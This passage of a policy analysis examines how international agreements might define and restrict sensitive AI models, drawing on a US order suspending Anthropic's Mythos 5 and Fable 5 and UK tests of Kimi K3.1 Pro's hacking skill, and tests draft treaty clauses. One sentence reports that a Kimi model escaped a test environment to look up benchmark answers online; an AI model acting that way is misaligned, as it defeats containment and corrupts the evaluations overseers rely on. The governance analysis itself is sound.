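The regulation concerned military intelligence services in a few countries, but the order affected everyone who used either model. In its letter, the department reasoned that the models might be diverted to those services. A spy can open an account through a company in Canada or Singapore, so controlling access only from China and Russia would leave a gap. The department therefore required a licence for every destination. It also required one for foreign persons inside the United States, since they might pass on what they learned. Under American law, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident is a foreign person, so the rule covered some of the Anthropic engineers who would have to repair the safeguards. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so it blocked all users.

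Each step closes a real gap but also restricts more people who are not its target. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If there were 200 million users and 10,000 of them worked for the intelligence services in question, the shutdown would have cut off about 20,000 other people for each intelligence worker. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

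A treaty that restricts access for "military end users" could widen in the same way. Drafters can limit this by requiring a government to show why a narrower measure, such as blocking certain countries or checking the identity of heavy users, would fail. They should also ask providers what customer information they can verify, because a rule based on nationality is a ban in practice if the provider knows only its customers' email addresses.

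### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, made the government's case most forcefully. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way that made a "cyber weapon" usable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. An official told Axios that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defences.

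There is a good argument for acting quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. If the safeguards on the public version had failed completely, every day of consultation would have given attackers another day with the full model. But the government has published no evidence of such a failure. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought better of the safeguards than its order implied.

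In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected to recalling a product over a narrow weakness, since every developer's safeguards probably have some. It argued that under that standard, no leading company could release a new model.

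Security specialists worried more about losing the tool. An open letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Others suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and how a company could remove it. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic but supports the critics who said a voluntary scheme had become compulsory.

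*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review. Kessler made the pressure on companies fairly explicit in July, telling Congress that developers now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

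The courts have not settled whether hosted access is an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's claim that the department exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. The department withdrew the order a week later, leaving no order for the court to overturn. Other governments therefore could not rely on the June letters as an established American interpretation of "export".

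### A framework that nobody else can read

In early August the White House finished the framework that the June order had called for but decided not to publish it. Unlike the benchmark, the framework was not classified, but an official told Axios that this didn't oblige the government to "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Selected companies saw it at a White House meeting and agreed to take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

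People briefed on the meetings leaked part of the definition to Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026). They said that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. The framework does not cover open models.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish the kinds of harm that count, the procedure and the developer's rights without revealing how to break into a computer. In August, senators asked for public standards and the legal authority behind any restriction, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework.

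The United States would have trouble offering this definition to another country. Bessent wants the dialogue with China to cover assessing advanced models before release. But Chinese officials can't apply a threshold they aren't allowed to see, and Washington is unlikely to show them a benchmark run by the NSA. If Beijing replied with a secret threshold of its own, each side could label the other's models at will. Excluding open models would be an even bigger problem for Washington, because a treaty that used the leaked definition would cover America's leading products but leave out China's, almost all of which are open.

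Allies have reasons to hesitate too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. US senators quoted by MeriTalk warned that a "black-box" process could push foreign buyers towards Chinese models.

### What a designation should contain

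The June order named two products but gave no general description of what made them sensitive. A developer with a similar model couldn't tell whether its model would be next, and it was unclear from the names alone whether the order would cover a retrained version of either product. Mayer Brown notes that the department could instead have listed the technical features of concern in a temporary category of the export control list, where every developer could read them.

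An agreement could require each government to explain its labels in a standard form:

> A party that designates a model as sensitive shall state (a) the versions covered, and whether the designation applies to the weights, hosted access or both; (b) which criterion in Annex A the model meets, and what kind of evidence shows this; (c) which users and uses are restricted; and (d) what result would end the designation. It shall give the developer this statement and 72 hours to respond before a restriction on hosted access takes effect, unless an attack using the model is under way. A designation ends after 30 days unless the party renews it and gives reasons.

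The 72-hour waiting period would have given Anthropic time to show officials that weaker models could find the same flaws, or to block the behaviour. It would also have left a dangerous model online for three more days if the officials were right. That is a reasonable risk for a hosted model, which the provider can monitor and switch off at any time. A waiting period would be a mistake for open weights, because announcing that they will soon be restricted gives everyone a reason to download them. The wording therefore limits the waiting period to hosted access.

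Paragraph (b) needs a rule for weaknesses in safeguards. If any failure counted, an exemption for hosted models with working safeguards, like the one drafted earlier for hacking skills, would lapse after the first minor bypass. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are working on a scale for judging such failures. It rates a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon report would have scored low on the first two criteria.

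Governments could adopt these questions, but they shouldn't leave the scoring to the developer, which loses sales if the answer is "serious". Under a joint agreement, a panel could set the scores at which a hosted model loses and regains its exemption. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the restriction with the department that had imposed it. Its improved classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but no published rule specified whether 99% was enough.

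## Testing a draft definition on eight cases

Drafters can find many of a definition's faults before anyone signs the agreement if they apply the wording to particular models and record whether each one counts as sensitive. This section tests five one-sentence drafts.

| Short name | Draft definition |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | A model is sensitive if its training took more than 10^26 operations. |
| 10^25 | A model is sensitive if its training took more than 10^25 operations. |
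| Danger score | A model is sensitive if, with its safeguards off, it reaches the level in Annex A for hacking or biology. |
| Purpose | A model is sensitive if its supplier intends it for a use or user listed in Annex B. |
| Two-stage | A model needs testing if its training took more than 10^25 operations or its developer spent more than $1 billion on AI models in the past year, and it is sensitive if it reaches the level in Annex A. |

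The drafts can't be applied without annexes, so this section uses placeholder contents. A model reaches the hacking level if it takes over a simulated company network with ordinary defences in at least 15% of attempts. It reaches the biology level if it raises novices' success rate at the main laboratory steps by 10 percentage points. Annex B lists three uses (choosing targets for weapons, making biological or chemical weapons, and attacking hospitals or power networks) and two kinds of user (armed forces and terrorist groups). The US and Chinese governments would probably refuse to list their own armed forces, but without them the purpose draft would not cover most military use.

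### Four real models

In June, the United States restricted both versions of one Anthropic model: Mythos 5, which is available to selected partners, and Fable 5, which is sold to the public with safeguards. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but that doesn't establish whether these two are above or below that threshold.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model available to customers on its own servers on 23 October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training.

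Its total compute is unknown. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the older model's information page, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. But Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that the company has not disclosed the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the chip-hours. A predecessor offers a rough guide. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), that model learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 used the same number, its first stage of training took

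6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 operations,

which is 3% below the 10^25 line. The extra training would then probably have pushed K3.1 Pro over it. Reaching 10^26 in the first stage would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, which seems unlikely, but an official can't base a verdict on a guess about a company's data. Moonshot may also have a reason to keep its chip count private. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking*, reports that the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

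Much more is known about what the model can do. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of developing exploits in a British and American assessment that July. It did not manage to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The British institute judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone gave it initial access, according to The Decoder.

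Three months of further work changed that. Constantin reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data to limit misuse, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Removing the material reduced the gain over K3 from about 57 points to about 48.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. K3.1 Pro succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches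 Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic had kept this hacking skill to selected partners in June, and five months later it was available to download.

The best estimates for both models are above the 15% stand-in level, but each is based on only ten attempts. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and from about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. If Annex A had set the level at 25%, K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model, would have been sensitive and Mythos 5, the American one, would not, because of a single attack. More attempts would help, and they are cheap. If a model's true success rate is 20%, it would take about 250 attempts to show that the rate is above 15%, at a cost of roughly $10,000 if failures cost as much as successes.

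The fourth real model is Evo 2, a DNA model trained with 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below both compute thresholds. The stand-in biology test doesn't suit it, because the test measures how much a model helps novices, and a novice could do little with a string of DNA letters. A trained biologist might do a good deal with one, so whether the definition covers Evo 2 is unknown until the delegations choose a test for experts.

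### Four invented ones

Published facts rarely cover military systems or models that nobody has announced, so the other four cases use assumed facts.

- **Drone:** A small image-recognition model in an armed drone picks out vehicles. Its training took 10^21 operations.
- **Staff chat model:** A military staff uses an ordinary chat model to summarise reports from the border. Its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and it falls well short of both danger levels.
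- **Small copy:** A small firm trains a model on the outputs of a sensitive one, and it learns enough to reach the hacking level.
- **Research model:** A large AI company uses an unreleased model only for its own AI research. The model hacks as well as Mythos 5, but the company has disclosed neither its compute nor any test results.

The small copy is about the size of a Japanese model described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which has 8.59 billion parameters and was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. Training at that scale takes 5.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold. Nobody has shown that a model this small could learn to take over a defended network, so this is a worst case. Training a model on another model's outputs is common, though. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training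 data for its Inkling model.

### The verdicts

| Case | 10^26 | 10^25 | Danger score | Purpose | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, limited access | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | Test, then restrict |
| Fable 5, with safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | Test, then restrict |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Evo 2 | No | No | Unknown | No | No test |
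| Drone | No | No | No | Yes | No test |
| Staff chat model | No | Yes | No | Yes | Test, no restriction |
| Small copy | No | No | Yes | No | No test |
| Research model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Test, result unknown |

Twelve of the 40 verdicts cannot be reached because facts are missing. The missing fact is training compute in nine of them and test results in the other three, so a duty to declare compute would improve these drafts more than any rewording.

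The purpose draft has no unknowns because suppliers usually announce what their products are for, but this certainty is misleading. Judging each user's intentions would be fairer, and the answers for Fable 5, K3.1 Pro, Evo 2 and the small copy would then all become unknown.

K3.1 Pro's result under the two-stage draft is the strangest in the table. A government institute has measured the model's danger and published the measurement, but it doesn't count under the draft until someone either establishes that the model was big enough to need testing or obtains Moonshot's accounts.

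### Scoring the drafts for two purposes

To count errors, we have to decide which cases each agreement ought to cover. The first agreement requires governments to report serious incidents to each other. The second restricts access to keep dangerous abilities from non-state groups.

| Case | Report its incidents? | Restrict access to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Yes | No, while its safeguards hold |
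| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Evo 2 | No, since an accident would be a laboratory's | No, on present evidence |
| Drone | Yes, since a wrong target could start a crisis | No, since a group would lack the armed drone |
| Staff chat model | Yes, since a false report could do the same | No |
| Small copy | Yes | Yes |
| Research model | Yes | Yes, since thieves could take it |

Some of these answers are debatable, and a delegation that changed them would get different scores. The answer on reporting K3.1 Pro's incidents is fairly hard to dispute. Constantin notes that in August the model's predecessor escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

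Under the two-stage draft, a case counts as covered by the reporting duty if it needs testing, and by the restriction if it also reaches the danger level.

| Draft | Reporting: misses | Reporting: false alarms | Reporting: unknown | Restricting: misses | Restricting: false alarms | Restricting: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
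| Danger score | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Purpose | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Two-stage | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For reporting incidents, the two-stage draft does best, followed by the danger score, the 10^25 compute threshold, the 10^26 threshold and the purpose definition. For restricting access, the danger score does best, and the 10^26 threshold ranks above 10^25. The thresholds switch places because the lower one covers the staff chat model. Covering that model is useful for accident reporting, but restricting it would harm users by taking away a safe product. Eight cases, half of them invented to expose faults, can't show how often each draft would fail in practice.

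Both compute drafts fail to cover the drone, whose danger comes from the weapon it is attached to, and the small copy, which got its skill from a model that someone else trained. The 10^26 draft also fails to cover the staff chat model when the duty is to report incidents.

The danger score doesn't flag the drone or the staff chat model because neither can hack or help make a virus, though either could set off a crisis. It wrongly flags Fable 5 because testers switch off the safeguards that make the public version safer. Testing without safeguards is still right for any model that might leak, and CAISI tested the American closed models this way when it compared them with Kimi K3.

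The draft that defines sensitive AI by its intended purpose misses every model with a dangerous capability, because the suppliers all intend their models for legitimate uses. It covers the two military cases, which helps with reporting, but taking software away from an army doesn't serve the aim of an agreement about terrorists and criminals.

The two-stage draft does not require testing the small copy, because neither the model nor the firm is large enough to trigger it. It also misclassifies Fable 5 in the same way the danger score does.

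### Repairing the two-stage draft

The danger score has the better record on restricting access, but using it alone would require testing every model in the world. A first stage that picks out candidates makes testing practical. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, and a threshold of 10^25 would include more.

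Those projections also leave out two of the cases here. Epoch AI counts a model and its further-trained versions as one, and doesn't count unannounced models. This is sensible for studying large training runs, but a treaty that counted the same way would have let K3's weak July results be used to judge K3.1 Pro in October.

The repaired clause therefore treats further training as a reason to test again. It also adds ways for biology models and copies to qualify for testing, and it counts a test result regardless of the model's size.

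> 1. A developer shall declare a model to its government before anyone outside the training team uses it, if (a) training the model and its earlier versions took more than 10^25 operations in total, or more than 10^23 if most of the training data is biological sequences; (b) the model is general-purpose, and the developer and all bodies under common control with it, including those of a state, together spent more than $1 billion on AI models in the past year; or (c) the developer started from a sensitive model's weights, collected any of a sensitive model's outputs on hacking or biology, or collected more than 1 billion tokens of its other outputs.
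>
> 2. The government shall test each declared model within 60 days, with its safeguards off and after brief further training on the tasks in Annex A. The developer shall not publish the weights until the test is complete. A further-trained version is a new model, but one test may cover several versions made in the same way.
>
> 3. A model of any size is sensitive if it reaches the level in Annex A in this test, or in any party's test that the joint panel confirms. If a developer does not supply a fact that paragraph 1 requires, the government shall treat the model as one that needs testing.
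>
> 4. Nobody shall publish the weights of a sensitive model. A supplier shall give access only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, but may offer hosted access to anyone while tests show that the safeguards keep the model below the level in Annex A.
>
> 5. A party shall notify the others within 24 hours of learning that a declared model, or any AI system that selects targets or informs a decision to use force, has killed someone, entered a computer system without permission, or done something that another party could mistake for an attack.

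Under this clause, the reporting duty covers all seven cases it should. It also covers Evo 2, a false alarm that requires a declaration and an occasional extra message. The restriction covers Mythos 5, K3.1 Pro, the small copy and the research model if their developers declare them, and it leaves Fable 5 on sale while its safeguards hold. Only Evo 2 stays undecided until somebody tests it. These results make the clause look better than it is, because its wording was fitted to these eight cases. A delegation should try it on eight others before trusting it.

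The 60-day period in paragraph 2 is based on the case of K3.1 Pro. AISI published its comparison 46 days after Moonshot put the model on its servers, but by then the weights had been public for about a month. If the clause had applied, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights when the result came out. Applying the clause now could restrict the next version, but it couldn't recall the K3.1 Pro weights.

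The delay would be a significant burden for companies that publish their weights. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, so a wait of up to 60 days could take up most of the time before its next model. The Chinese government would probably ask for a shorter test, and 30 days might be a reasonable concession to secure its agreement if both sides prepared their tests in advance.

### Obeying the words and defeating the aim

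A government or company that disliked the repaired clause could still comply with it and get most of what it wanted.

The phrase "outside the training team" gives companies an incentive to enlarge that team. If a company assigned 3,000 researchers to it, they could all use an undeclared model for a year to speed up their work. The parties could cap the team at, say, 50 people, or start the clock when the first stage of training ends.

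A developer could also publish a model trained without hacking material, as Moonshot did, and an unconnected group could later publish the missing data with instructions for adding it. The further training in paragraph 2 is meant to catch this, but testers would underestimate the hacking ability the group could restore if they trained the model only briefly or on poor data. They should use at least as much data and computing as the actor named in Annex A could afford.

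Copying through an intermediary is harder to stop. One firm could collect outputs from a sensitive model and use them to train a model that stays below the danger level. A second firm could then collect outputs from the new model. Paragraph 1(c) doesn't apply to the second firm because it has taken nothing directly from a sensitive model. Extending the rule to all of a model's ancestors would bring in nearly the whole industry. It is probably better to accept this gap and rely on paragraph 3, which lets any party test a suspicious model once it is public.

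Governments could also exploit gaps in the draft. A lenient government could run ten attempts, see one success and clear the model without lying, so Annex A should set a minimum number of attempts. A government could also license a company to publish weights through a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement, unless the text covers companies that a party's nationals control. Or it could hide a serious fault among hundreds of trivial ones each month by reporting every fault within 24 hours. Requiring each notice to name the harm and rank its seriousness would make this easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it.

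A supplier could also abuse the exception for hosted access by choosing testers who are unlikely to defeat its safeguards, then taking weeks to respond when someone else defeats them. The joint panel should choose the testers, and the exception should lapse on the day the panel confirms a reliable way around the safeguards.

### A checklist for any draft

1. Write down what happens to a model once it is sensitive, and whether a miss or a false alarm would then cost more.
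2. Attach each duty to a named thing: the model, the system around it, the developer or the use.
3. Apply the wording to a hosted model, an open-weight one, a specialised one, a copy, a military system and a model that nobody has announced.
4. Count the verdicts that depend on facts no one has to disclose. For each, add a duty to disclose or a rule for what to assume.
5. Fix the test conditions, including the safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts and who has to prove what.
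6. Make further training reopen the verdict.
7. Check that the decision comes before the weights are public.
8. Ask a colleague to obey every word and still defeat the aim, first as your own government and then as the other side.
9. Repeat the exercise with cases that nobody had in mind when writing the draft.
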